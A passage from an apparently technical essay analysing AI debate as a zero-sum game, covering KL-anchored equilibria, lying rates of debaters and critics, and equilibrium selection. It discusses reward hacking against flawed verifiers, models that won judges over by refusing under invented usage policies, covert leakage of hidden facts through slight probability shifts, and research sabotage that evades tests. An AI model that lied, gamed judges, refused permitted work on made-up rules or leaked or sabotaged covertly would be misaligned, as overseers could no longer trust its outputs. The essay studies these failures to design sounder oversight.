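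*Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm* (2010) derives a formula for a constant of this kind, the condition measure of a matrix game, from the payoff matrix. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) proves that similar constants are positive in games with many moves, but they also depend on the game. Nobody can write down the payoff matrix of a real debate, so a developer can't calculate κ and would have to use observed debates to estimate how much lying lowers a debater's payoff.

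Even a good κ guarantees honesty only if the Nash equilibrium is honest. In the challenge game with a false-alarm cost of c = 1, the answerer lies 25% of the time in equilibrium. If it lies less often, the critic can gain the difference by always accepting, and if it lies more often, the critic can gain three times the difference by always challenging. An exploitability of 0.03 therefore means that the answerer lies between 22% and 26% of the time. Lower exploitability narrows this range around 25%.

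### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria of prover-estimator debate, which the first section introduced, give correct answers. To do this, they designed a game in which a wrong answer carries a known penalty. The debate is about a yes-or-no question and runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
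2. The prover claims that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator states a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws answers from it and works out what they imply for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs, on average, from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
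4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it.
5. After d rounds, a human judgment replaces the estimator's draw and settles the last claim.

If a dishonest prover hides one false subclaim among q so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can assign each subclaim a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one the prover picks, the estimator is probably off by only 1/q, so the prover gains little.

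An honest prover needs provability and stability to win. Provability means that some strategy available to the prover answers the question and all the subclaims correctly. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρδ chance of being wrong. The two-thirds majority of papers from the first section has ρ = 4. If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ = q. When no stable decomposition exists, an honest prover can lose, so the protocol rejects some true answers, but a dishonest prover still can't profit on average against a good estimator.

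The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start to 1 at the end. An estimator that misstates a probability early must later contradict either itself or the judge, and the larger reward at that point outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

On questions where both conditions hold, an honest prover therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. For any prover that answers correctly a fraction 1 − γ of the time, some estimator limits its average payoff to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, in proportion to 1/η².

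For an error allowance ε, the theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires provability and stability each to fail on at most a fraction η of questions. It covers approximate equilibria in which the prover commits first and neither side can gain more than α, where α < η. The prover's equilibrium payoff is at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α because the good estimator strategy exists, and at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − α because the honest strategy exists. Together these bounds give γ < 5ε. This again uses the step ℓ ≤ loss/g, now with g = 1/ρ^(d+1).

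### Whether an anchored equilibrium qualifies

The players in an anchored equilibrium choose at the same time, while the theorem assumes a prover who moves first. That difference turns out not to matter for the argument. The honest prover's guarantee holds against every estimator, including the one at the anchored equilibrium, so the same two inequalities give

γ ≤ 3ε + ρ^(d+1) × (the prover's gain + the estimator's gain),

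where the gains are what each player could add by switching to the honest prover strategy or to the good estimator strategy. Their sum is at most the exploitability. The reverse doesn't hold for the estimator. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* notes that in zero-sum games a leader's equilibrium strategy is also a Nash strategy, but the follower's reply is generally highly exploitable if the leader hasn't committed.

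The size of τ is a more serious problem. By the bound at the start of this section, the two gains are at most τ·log(1/μ) and τ·log(1/ν), where μ and ν here are the reference probabilities of the honest prover strategy and the good estimator strategy. With ρ = 4, two rounds and ε = 0.01, which would guarantee 95% correct answers, a right answer is worth 1/64 (about 0.016) more than a wrong one, and the two gains together must stay below 0.0003. If both probabilities are one half, τ can be at most about 0.0002, and if both are 1/1000, at most about 0.00002. These limits are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. Still, at τ = 0.1, a payoff difference of 0.016 changes the odds of a correct answer by only 17%, so the prover would answer much as its reference does.

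The estimator's reference probability is also hard to know. The proof constructs the good estimator by an optimization that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a compact strategy exists but gives no way to find it. If the reference gives that strategy zero probability, the bound is infinite for any positive τ.

The theorem also treats each strategy as a single function from questions and messages to replies, whereas an anchored prover mixes over everything in its reference's support. The honest prover's guarantee still holds, because it holds against every estimator and so against any mixture of them. The estimator's guarantee may fail, because the proof builds an estimator against one fixed prover, and that estimator need not do well against a prover who secretly draws its strategy each time. If both players could see the prover's random draws in advance, the prover would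 count as a single function again, but the game would differ from the one whose anchored equilibrium we started with.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can check whether training worked by looking at the prover's average payoff, since a payoff near 1/ρ^(d+1) would mean mostly correct answers. This check relies on the estimator being close to a best reply. If a penalty keeps the estimator from getting that close, the prover can earn the same payoff from wrong answers that the estimator fails to detect. In the example above, a prover that is always wrong can pass the check when the estimator falls 0.016 short of a best reply.

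## How much lying remains in an anchored debate

An anchored debater never completely gives up a lie that its reference policy sometimes tells, but the rate can be anything from negligible to nearly 100%. In the two-answer game, the exponential tilt gives the rate exactly. Honesty earns g more than lying whatever the opponent does, so

π(lie)/π(honest) = μ(lie)/μ(honest) · exp(−g/τ).

The opponent's strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so each debater's lying rate depends only on its own reference, its own penalty and the judge's margin. We calculated the rates in the table for a reference that lies 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9).

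| Penalty strength τ | g = 0.2 | g = 0.01 | g = −0.1 (misled judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 9.8% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005% | 6.3% | 94% |
| Toward 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the KL penalty at τ = 0.1, a debater facing a good judge still lies in about one of every 68 answers, while under Nash play it would never lie. With the misled judge, the same penalty limits lying to 23% of answers, compared with 100% under Nash play. The penalty pulls play toward the reference policy in both cases, and whether that helps depends on the sign of g.

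Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models on a game with the same structure. Two policies each answer a prompt, a preference model gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and a KL penalty discourages both policies from moving away from a shared reference. One reason they give for the penalty is that a developer may need to stay close to "a known safe policy". With only two possible answers, this is the two-answer game, and the preference model gives probability ½ + g that a person would prefer the honest answer.

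The middle column, where lying stays close to the reference rate, may be a common case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates on code and logic problems, with a weaker model judging stronger ones. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Debate had no effect for two pairings of models, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling answers apart and the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken.

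### A judge who is right on most questions

A real judge will have a positive margin on some questions and a negative one on others, but the developer sets a single τ for all of them. Suppose the margin is 0.2 on nine questions in ten and −0.1 on the tenth. With the same 10% reference, debaters lie 7.4% of the time overall at τ = 0.5, 3.7% at τ = 0.1 and 4.7% at τ = 0.05. The minimum is about 3.6%, near τ = 0.09. As τ goes to 0, the rate returns to 10%, because debaters then always lie on questions with a negative margin and never on the others. If the margin is −0.1 on three questions in ten instead of one, the minimum is 7.3%, near τ = 0.16.

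So a positive penalty can produce fewer lies than either the reference or Nash play, and the best penalty is stronger when the judge is wrong more often. To find the best penalty, the developer would have to know how often the judge is wrong and by how much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a single policy trained on a flawed reward, where a strong penalty limits the policy to what the reference can do and a weak one lets it exploit the flaws.

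Unlike the 10% lie in the table, a lie that the reference almost never tells can stay rare as τ falls and then quickly become common. If a trick has reference probability ε and beats honesty by a margin of |g|, it becomes more likely than honesty once τ falls below about |g|/log(1/ε). For a one-in-a-million trick that beats an honest answer 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.029. The debater uses this trick 2% of the time at τ = 0.04 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.02, so a developer who lowers τ gradually would see little warning.

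Training does find such tricks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against judges that were themselves trained to imitate a larger model. Some of the small models learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy they had made up, and then to add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The larger model rated these answers highly. In creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one such model won about 90% of comparisons with a much stronger system. Liu and colleagues left out a KL penalty because it had not improved performance. Some penalty might still have stopped the trick, but this is evidence that a penalty is not an easy fix.

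### Errors that the judge can't see

A judge may reject most bad answers and still be unable to tell certain errors from the truth. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a single model rewarded by an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program. They call a wrong answer that passes the check a "hack".

A hack and a correct answer get the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays the same as in the reference. Hacks can still become much more common. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, hacks 2% of the time and fails the check otherwise, then at τ = 0.2 the anchored policy is correct 79% of the time and hacks 16% of the time, and hacks are still one in six accepted answers.

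Moya and colleagues show that actual training can do worse. They model it as gradient ascent on the rate of accepted answers, without a penalty, and find that the share of hacks among accepted answers can grow. One cause is that a parameter change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor hacks over correct answers. The other is that hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so growth in their share can lead to more growth. If hacks make up a larger share of accepted answers than they did in the reference, training has not reached the anchored policy.

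They also prove that no method using only the record of the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The same record can fit two different accounts of which accepted answers are correct, and a correction that helps if one account is true can do harm if the other is. The result also applies to a KL penalty, which uses no other information. They propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness, which amounts to restoring a positive margin where the check had none.

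### An entropy bonus in place of an honest reference

A plain entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, and it can produce far more lying than a mostly honest reference at the same τ. Suppose there is one honest answer and 99 lies, each of which loses to honesty by the same margin, with g/τ = 2. Under a uniform reference, the odds of lying are 99·exp(−2) ≈ 13.4, so the debater lies 93% of the time. Under a reference that gives the 99 lies a total probability of 10%, the debater lies 1.5% of the time, as in the two-answer game.

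The uniform reference gives every answer the same probability, so a debater lies more if we list more false answers or more wordings of the same one. Going from 99 possible lies to 9,999 raises the lying rate from 93% to 99.9%. With an honest reference, the number of possible lies doesn't matter, only their total probability under the reference. Reducing the lying rate to 1% with 99 possible lies requires a g/τ of 9.2 under the uniform reference but only 2.4 under the honest one, so for the same g, the honest reference allows a τ almost four times as large.

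A language model has an enormous number of possible responses. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) bounds how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus falls short of the best one. One term of the bound is τ times the logarithm of the number of possible responses divided by the number of best responses. This is the τ·log(1/μ(a*)) term from the previous section, with a uniform reference and the tied best replies pooled. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the logarithm of the number of possible 100-token texts is about 1,190. Most of those texts are gibberish, which a judge would punish harder than a plausible lie, but if payoffs run from 0 to 1, no text can score more than 1 below the best response.

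Shen tested the effect in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when ten or fifteen of them were optimal but not when only a handful were. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, measured it in a small language model learning to reach a target number from a few given numbers. When answers could be up to 32 tokens long, a bonus weight of 0.01 lowered the share of problems solved by 30 percentage points. At 512 tokens, the model solved almost none with that weight and 64% without a bonus. A weight of 0.0001 helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. They attribute this to the bonus moving a little probability to invalid tokens at every step. If it moves ε per token, an answer of T tokens contains no invalid tokens with probability (1 − ε)^T.

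The range of workable weights can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a mathematics model became almost random by training step 40 with a weight of 0.005, but not with 0.001. Shen, and Huang and colleagues, arrived at similar remedies, which apply the bonus only to tokens that are already plausible under the model. This moves the target away from the uniform policy and toward the model's existing policy. These experiments all trained a single model with no opponent, and none measured lying. They are evidence about the drawbacks of a uniform reference, but a developer would still have to make sure that the plausible tokens were mostly honest.

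### A critic who seldom objects

In the challenge game, the cost of a lie depends on the other player. Take the version with no cost for a false alarm (c = 0), where every Nash equilibrium has an honest answerer. Let ℓ be the answerer's lying rate and q the critic's challenge rate. Lying earns the answerer 1 − 3q more than honesty, and challenging earns the critic 3ℓ more than accepting. If the reference answerer lies 2% of the time and the reference critic challenges 2% of the time, then

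ℓ/(1 − ℓ) = (2/98)·exp((1 − 3q)/τ) and q/(1 − q) = (2/98)·exp(3ℓ/τ).

The next table solves these two equations together. Its last column repeats the calculation with a reference critic that challenges half the time.

| Penalty strength τ | Lying rate (reference challenges 2%) | Challenge rate (reference challenges 2%) | Lying rate (reference challenges 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
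| 0.5 | 10.8% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 17.3% | 14% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 27.8% | 0.013% |
| 0.01 | 1.07% | 33.5% | about 0 |

With the reluctant critic, the lying rate first rises far above the reference's 2% as the penalty weakens, because the answerer starts exploiting the critic before the critic has much reason to respond. The rate then falls, but only in proportion to τ, from 9.8% at τ = 0.1 to 1.07% at τ = 0.01.

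Lying can't become rare until the critic challenges about a third of the time, since below that rate a lie pays. The reference critic's odds of challenging are 2 to 98, and odds of 1 to 2 are 24.5 times as high. By the critic's equation, it needs

3ℓ/τ = log 24.5 ≈ 3.2, so ℓ ≈ 1.07τ.

The critic departs from its reference only if the gain from challenging outweighs the penalty, and challenging brings a gain only when there are lies to catch. The equilibrium therefore contains just enough lies to give the critic that incentive.

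For any reference challenge rate ν below a third, the same steps give a lying rate of ℓ ≈ (τ/3)·log((1 − ν)/(2ν)) at small τ. This formula doesn't depend on the reference answerer. Cutting the reference answerer's lying rate by a factor of 200, to one in 10,000 answers, only lowers the lying rate at τ = 0.01 from 1.07% to 1.04%. Raising the reference critic's challenge rate from 2% to 20% cuts lying by more than three quarters. The τ in the formula is the critic's, so weakening the penalty on the critic alone would also reduce lying.

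A reference pair can thus lie rarely and still be a poor anchor. The pair that lies 2% of the time and challenges 2% of the time has an exploitability of 0.98, since an answerer who always lied would earn 0.94 against its critic. If the critic instead challenges half the time, the exploitability is 0.04. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves that the anchored equilibrium's exploitability is at most ε + R·√(4ε/τ), where ε is the exploitability of the reference pair and R is the largest payoff. With R = 2 and ε = 0.04, the bound is 0.29 at τ = 10 but too loose to be useful at τ = 0.1. A strong penalty is therefore safe if the reference is already hard to exploit.

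One of the tests Buhl and colleagues propose for exploration hacking would also detect a critic like this one. The developer freezes the answerer and trains the critic further, here without its penalty. At τ = 0.1, the answerer's average payoff would drop from 0.02 to −0.20 as the critic learned to challenge every answer. A large drop means the penalty had been holding the critic back and the answerer was benefiting from this.

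### When false alarms are costly

If the critic loses as much from a false alarm as from missing a lie (c = 1), the answerer lies 25% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. With the 2% references and τ = 0.2, it lies 33% of the time, more than in either its reference or the Nash equilibrium. The critic challenges 9% of the time, so 30% of answers are accepted lies, compared with 19% in the Nash equilibrium and 2% if both players follow their references.

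Adding a penalty toward a mostly honest pair of strategies can produce more lying than having no penalty. Without a penalty, the answerer lies 25% of the time. With one, it lies 31% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 26% at τ = 0.01. The penalty is equally strong for both players, but at these values its effect on the critic increases lying more than its effect on the answerer reduces it. At τ = 1, the answerer lies only 5% of the time, because the penalty is too strong for it to exploit the critic fully. Once τ is small, the excess over 25% shrinks roughly in proportion to τ, so the lying rate approaches 25% rather than zero.

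### Exponential and linear fading

How fast lying disappears depends on what a lie earns against the opponent's play as τ goes to 0. If the lie still loses by δ, its odds shrink like exp(−δ/τ). This happens in the two-answer game with a positive margin, and in the challenge game when the reference critic challenges more than a third of the time. In the two-answer game with g = 0.2, cutting τ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the lying rate from 1.5% to about one in four billion.

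With a reluctant critic and c = 0, the critic's challenge rate settles at exactly one third, where lying and honesty earn the same payoff. The lying rate is then whatever makes the anchored critic challenge a third of the time. That rate is proportional to τ rather than exponentially small, so cutting τ tenfold cuts lying only about tenfold. This is why the faster result in the previous section required actions outside the Nash equilibrium's support to be strictly worse.

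The challenge game with c = 0 also shows that exploitability can shrink as slowly as the previous section's bound allows, since it is about 2.1τ when τ is small. Debate depends on one debater exposing the other's lies, so we should expect exploitability to shrink only linearly in τ whenever the reference debater rarely challenges false answers. A developer can measure how often the reference challenges them, which may be easier than measuring how often it lies.

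### References that never lie

If the reference gives a lie zero probability, the equilibrium does too at every τ, even when the judge is misled. In the challenge game with c = 1, an answerer with such a reference is always honest. It earns less than the game's value of 0.25 because the critic learns to accept nearly everything, but this does not hurt the developer.

Such a reference is hard to build. A list of forbidden sentences isn't enough, because the same sentence can be true in answer to one question and false in answer to another. The reference would have to recognize lies in every context, and a system that could do that would leave little for the debate to settle. The judge's verdicts can't supply this knowledge either. Moya and colleagues prove that, for any method that uses the verdicts to predict whether an accepted answer is correct, there is a possible truth under which the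 method is wrong at least half the time.

Language models also don't give any token a probability of exactly zero by themselves, because the softmax function makes every probability positive. A developer has to add the zeros, for instance by sampling only from the most likely tokens. This can remove an unusual but decisive rebuttal, as can deleting rare actions after training.

Giving challenges zero probability in the critic's reference does more harm than giving lies zero probability in the answerer's reference does good. If the reference critic never challenges, neither does the anchored one, and at τ = 0.1 an answerer whose reference lies 2% of the time then lies 99.8% of the time. Ruling out lies in the answerer's reference can also leave the critic untrained. With c = 0 and an answerer that can't lie, challenging earns the critic nothing extra, so it stays at its reference rate of 2%.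 If the developer later lifts the restriction on the answerer, a lie earns 0.94 on average until the critic learns to challenge more often.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the penalty as the divergence between distributions over whole conversations. If the reference gives one turn zero probability, the anchored policy also avoids every conversation that contains that turn. A debater forbidden to state a falsehood might then be unable to state its opponent's false claim for the sake of argument, and so could not show that the claim leads to a contradiction.

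## Which equilibrium is reached as the penalty shrinks to zero

Every Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability, so when a game has several, we can't use exploitability to determine which one the players reach. Yet players may lie more or check less in one equilibrium than in another. With a fixed reference, the anchored equilibrium approaches one particular Nash equilibrium as τ goes to 0, and we can find it using only the saddle-point inequalities.

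### The nearest Nash pair

Let (x, y) be the anchored equilibrium at some τ, let (x*, y*) be any Nash equilibrium, and let S again be A's expected payoff with both penalties included. A can't raise S by switching to x*, and B can't lower it by switching to y*, so

S(x*, y) ≤ S(x, y) ≤ S(x, y*).

Leaving out the middle term and writing out the other two gives

u(x*, y) − τ·KL(x*‖μ) + τ·KL(y‖ν) ≤ u(x, y*) − τ·KL(x‖μ) + τ·KL(y*‖ν).

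A Nash strategy guarantees the value of the game, so u(x*, y) is at least that value and u(x, y*) is at most that value. The payoff on the left is therefore no smaller than the payoff on the right, and the inequality can hold only if the penalties satisfy

KL(x‖μ) + KL(y‖ν) ≤ KL(x*‖μ) + KL(y*‖ν).

At every τ, then, the anchored pair is at least as close to the references, in total, as any Nash pair is.

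Suppose each reference gives every action some probability, and let τ go to 0. The exploitability of the anchored pair goes to 0, so any pair it approaches is a Nash equilibrium, and by the inequality no other Nash equilibrium is closer to the references. In a zero-sum game, any Nash strategy for A forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for B, so the closest pair consists of each player's closest Nash strategy. That strategy is unique, because if two were equally close, their average would also be a Nash strategy and would be closer still, since the KL divergence is strictly convex. Each player's strategy therefore converges to the Nash strategy with the smallest KL divergence from its own reference, which statisticians call the information projection of the reference.

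Jacob and colleagues give each player its own penalty strength. The same steps then bound the sum of the divergences, each multiplied by its player's strength. If both strengths shrink in a fixed ratio, the limit is the same.

If the two references already form a Nash equilibrium, the right-hand side of the inequality can be zero, so the anchored players follow their references exactly at every τ. For example, in the challenge game with c = 0, an answerer whose reference is never to lie and a critic whose reference is to challenge half the time would keep those strategies.

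Applying the argument to two values of τ shows that the total divergence never falls as the penalty weakens, although one player's share can. When both references in that game have a 2% rate, we calculate a total divergence of 0.39 nats at τ = 0.25, 0.59 at τ = 0.1 and 0.70 in the limit. The answerer's share falls from 0.23 to 0.08 to 0.02 as the answerer returns to honesty, while the critic's share grows.

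### Greatest entropy and widest support

The divergence from a uniform reference is a constant minus the entropy, so a uniform reference selects the Nash strategy with the greatest entropy. For example, suppose A can also pass in the coin game from the first section, whose value is ⅓, and passing gives A a payoff of ⅓ whatever B does. A's Nash strategies are then all those that play tails twice as often as heads, from never passing to always passing. Of these, the uniform reference selects the one with 21.8% heads, 43.6% tails and 34.6% passing.

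Listing passing twice, as two actions with identical payoffs, doesn't otherwise change the game, but it raises the total probability of passing to 51.4%. A reference that divides a fixed probability between the two copies would keep the total at 34.6%.

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compares learning algorithms on games like these, including one with the same set of Nash strategies as the coin game with passing. One algorithm uses a reference that starts uniform and then follows the policy. It reached the Nash strategy with the highest entropy in all 162 random games on which both it and the main alternative converged. The alternative, which averages its past strategies and has no penalty, ended at a strategy with lower entropy in 94% of those games. Leal notes that Weed had already proved the principle for linear programs in 2018, and solving a zero-sum matrix game is a linear program.

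If the reference gives every action some probability, the selected Nash strategy also plays every action that appears in any of the player's Nash strategies. If it left out an action that another Nash strategy plays, mixing in a little of that other strategy would produce a third Nash strategy. The KL divergence falls infinitely steeply as a probability rises from zero, so the third strategy would be closer to the reference than the selected one, which is a contradiction. In the limit, a debater therefore still tells a lie with some probability if any of its Nash strategies uses that lie, even if others are completely honest.

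Bluffing in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, is a lie of this kind. The first player can bluff with the worst card at any rate from zero to a third without giving up any of the game's value. With a uniform reference policy, the predicted bluffing rate is about a fifth.

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested the rule in five small games, including Kuhn poker, with 75 fixed references, none of which was a Nash strategy. The measured probabilities followed the predicted ones with a slope of 0.97 and an average error of 0.012. Errors were largest in Kuhn poker. As the penalty there fell from 2 to 0.35, the bluffing rate moved from 31% to 16%, close to the predicted 15%, but exploitability was still 0.085. At 0.25, learning became unstable and the bluffing rate fell to 4%. The exact regularized equilibria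 keep approaching Nash play as the penalty shrinks further, so the instability comes from the learning algorithm. A developer who runs such an algorithm with a very small fixed penalty may not get the equilibrium that the proof describes.

### When the reference decides

If the judge can't tell truth from lies in the two-answer game (g = 0), every strategy is a Nash strategy, and the closest one to the reference is the reference itself. At every τ, a debater therefore lies as often as it does under its reference strategy, whether that is 10% or 90% of the time.

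At any positive g, honesty is the only Nash strategy, and both debaters become fully honest as τ shrinks to zero. The reference affects only how small τ must be to reach a given lying rate. At g = 0.2, a 1% lying rate requires τ = 0.083 if the reference lies 10% of the time, and τ = 0.017 if it lies 99.9% of the time. At any negative g, both debaters end up lying all the time.

The limit of the lying rate therefore jumps from 100% to 10% to 0% as g goes from negative to zero to positive. At a positive τ the change is gradual, because a margin much smaller than τ has almost the same effect as a tie. With g = −0.01 and τ = 0.1, the debater with the 10% reference lies 11% of the time, even though always lying is its only Nash strategy.

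In the challenge game with c = 0, the answerer has only one Nash strategy, but the critic can challenge at any rate from one third to 1. If the reference critic's rate is in that range, the critic's equilibrium rate converges to it as the penalty shrinks to zero. If the reference rate is lower, the equilibrium rate converges to one third, whether the reference rate is 2% or 20%. At that rate the answerer loses nothing by lying, so any small private gain from lying would make it lie.

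As the penalty shrinks to zero, an honest reference therefore favours truth only where the judge leaves ties. If the judge prefers one answer even slightly, that preference decides the outcome. Ties are to be expected in debate, because a judge who gives only a win or a loss ignores most of the differences between two winning arguments. In a zero-sum game with randomly drawn payoffs, by contrast, the reference would almost never matter in the limit, because such a game nearly always has a single Nash equilibrium.

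### Winning arguments that differ in what else they convey

Sometimes the tied arguments are all true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Many sets of evidence would establish this, and the debater can choose one that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The verdict is correct and every statement may be accurate, but the debater has chosen what the judge believes about the owner.

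They study the problem in a version of doubly-efficient debate. The prover reports, round by round, the probability of each next step of a long computation, and an opponent can challenge any report. The verifier rejects a challenged report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. A prover who knows a hidden yes-or-no fact can leak it by shifting every report slightly up for yes and down for no. If the shift Δ is small enough, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be, but the information leaked over T rounds grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the fact is fully revealed.

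The leak can be slow. Even under the settings that give the prover the most freedom, the largest safe shift is about 0.0004, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so the leak may be faster. A debater choosing among pieces of evidence about a bridge could also convey much more per statement than a prover who nudges probabilities, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

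An anchored debater with no stake in the bridge owner's reputation would choose among winning arguments as the reference does. If 30% of the reference's winning arguments point to neglect, so do 30% of the debater's in the limit as τ shrinks to zero. Suppose instead that the debater gains 0.01 from pointing to neglect, on a scale where winning is worth 1. By our arithmetic, it then does so 32% of the time at τ = 0.1, 54% at τ = 0.01 and nearly always at τ = 0.001. The anchor preserves the reference's mix of winning arguments only while τ is large compared with the debater's other interests, so lowering τ to get closer to Nash play gives those interests more influence.

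The alternative is to remove the tie. Holland and colleagues do this by letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. This catches any steady shift of at least c/√W, where c is a fixed constant. A prover who makes such a shift wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim wins at least three in five. Catching the largest shift that was safe before takes a window of at least 256 rounds, and the verifier has to do more work.

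*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that gives good research advice on each question but uses its free choices to sabotage the research over many questions. It proposes a game in which Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" outputs, and Alice then produces an output. Alice wins if her output passes the test. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that passes and scores about as well. Alice's defense is to spread her choices evenly over the high-scoring outputs, so that no test catches her often. If every output scores either high or low, an entropy bonus leads to the same strategy as its weight shrinks to zero. The post assumes that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, which would make at least half of Alice's outputs good.

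One commenter objected that half is a low standard and proposed a KL penalty toward a model that imitates careful humans instead. The two proposals select differently among tied outputs. If half of the high-scoring outputs are flawed, the uniform reference gives flawed outputs 50% of the time, but a reference whose high-scoring outputs are flawed 2% of the time gives them 2% of the time. The commenter preferred imitating people to using a base model (one trained only to predict text) as the reference, because a base model might itself be scheming. The post's author agreed that a KL penalty would be good to have as well, but objected that imitating people limits the system to human ability and requires people to keep supplying new samples during training.

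### Trembles and other selection rules

Economists have long had rules for choosing among Nash equilibria. Selten introduced one of them, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in 1975. In such an equilibrium, each player allows for the other's mistakes. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) defines it as a limit of equilibria in perturbed games, where players must give every action at least a small probability. The limit is taken as these forced mistakes, or trembles, vanish.

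In the challenge game with c = 0, this rule gives a different result from any we have seen so far. If the answerer accidentally lies even one time in a million, challenging is better for the critic than accepting, so the critic challenges every answer. Accepting is weakly dominated, meaning that it never does better than challenging and sometimes does worse.

| Selection rule | Critic challenges | Answerer's average loss from a lie |
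|---|---|---|
| Anchored limit, reference challenges 2% | 33% | 0 |
| Limiting logit equilibrium (uniform reference) | 50% | 0.5 |
| Anchored limit, reference challenges 80% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Trembling-hand perfection | 100% | 2 |

The rules select different equilibria because an anchored critic weighs its gain from challenging against τ. With a uniform reference, the answerer's probability of lying shrinks much faster than τ, so the critic soon gains too little from challenging to move its challenge probability away from one half. A trembling critic has no such penalty and responds to any gain. In Myerson's proper equilibrium, a stricter version of trembling-hand perfection, the critic also challenges everything.

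McKelvey and Palfrey obtained the limiting logit equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium, by letting the noise in the logit rule go to zero. They showed that this limit is unique in generic games, which exclude coincidental ties. The proof above shows that it is also unique in zero-sum games with ties.

Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, argue that theorists have been too quick to rule out weakly dominated actions, since laboratory subjects keep choosing them and school choice data show signs of the same. Their rule admits any Nash equilibrium that is the limit of noisy play in which a player uses one action more often than another only if it earns more. In the challenge game, this allows any challenge rate of at least one half. It rules out a rate of one third because challenging earns more than accepting as long as the answerer sometimes lies, so the critic can't accept more often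 than it challenges. An anchored critic can accept more often because its reference favors accepting, and so it can reach an equilibrium that this kind of noisy play never would.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose the critic sees the answer before deciding whether to challenge it, and can recognize a lie. An honest answer ends the game, and the payoffs are the same as before. Written as a table of plans, this is the challenge game with c = 0, so a penalty on the critic's whole plan leads to the same limit as before. If the penalty instead applies separately at each decision, a critic who faces a lie gains 3 by challenging it. With a reference that challenges 2% of lies, the critic then challenges 89% of them at τ = 0.5 and 100% in the limit. Under the penalty on the whole plan, it challenges 3.7% at τ = 0.5.

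McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) analyzes this second kind of noise by treating each decision point as a separate player with its own logit rule. In generic games, the limit is a sequential equilibrium, in which every player's plan is optimal from each decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. Here, the only sequentially rational plan is to always challenge a lie. McKelvey and Palfrey note that such predictions violate the invariance principle, under which two descriptions of a game with the same table of plans should lead to the same play.

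The same difficulty arises with trembles. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that an equilibrium robust to trembles at each decision can still use a weakly dominated overall plan, while quasi-perfect equilibrium can allow weakly dominated choices at single decisions. They propose a stricter concept that rules out both. In debate, the difference between plans and decisions matters most when the critic can recognize a lie. If it can't, it faces the same decision after every answer, and both penalties leave a reluctant critic at one third.

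## Magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that finds anchored equilibria

So far we have found anchored equilibria by solving both players' equations together, which is easy when each player has two actions. Training has to reach an anchored equilibrium through many small adjustments. Each debater changes its policy to do better against its current opponent, which is changing too.

### Why plain self-play cycles

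In the simplest update, called mirror descent, a player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Q(a) is the action's payoff against the opponent's current policy, and the step size η controls how much each update changes the player's policy. Policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network by making successful actions more likely, behave in much the same way.

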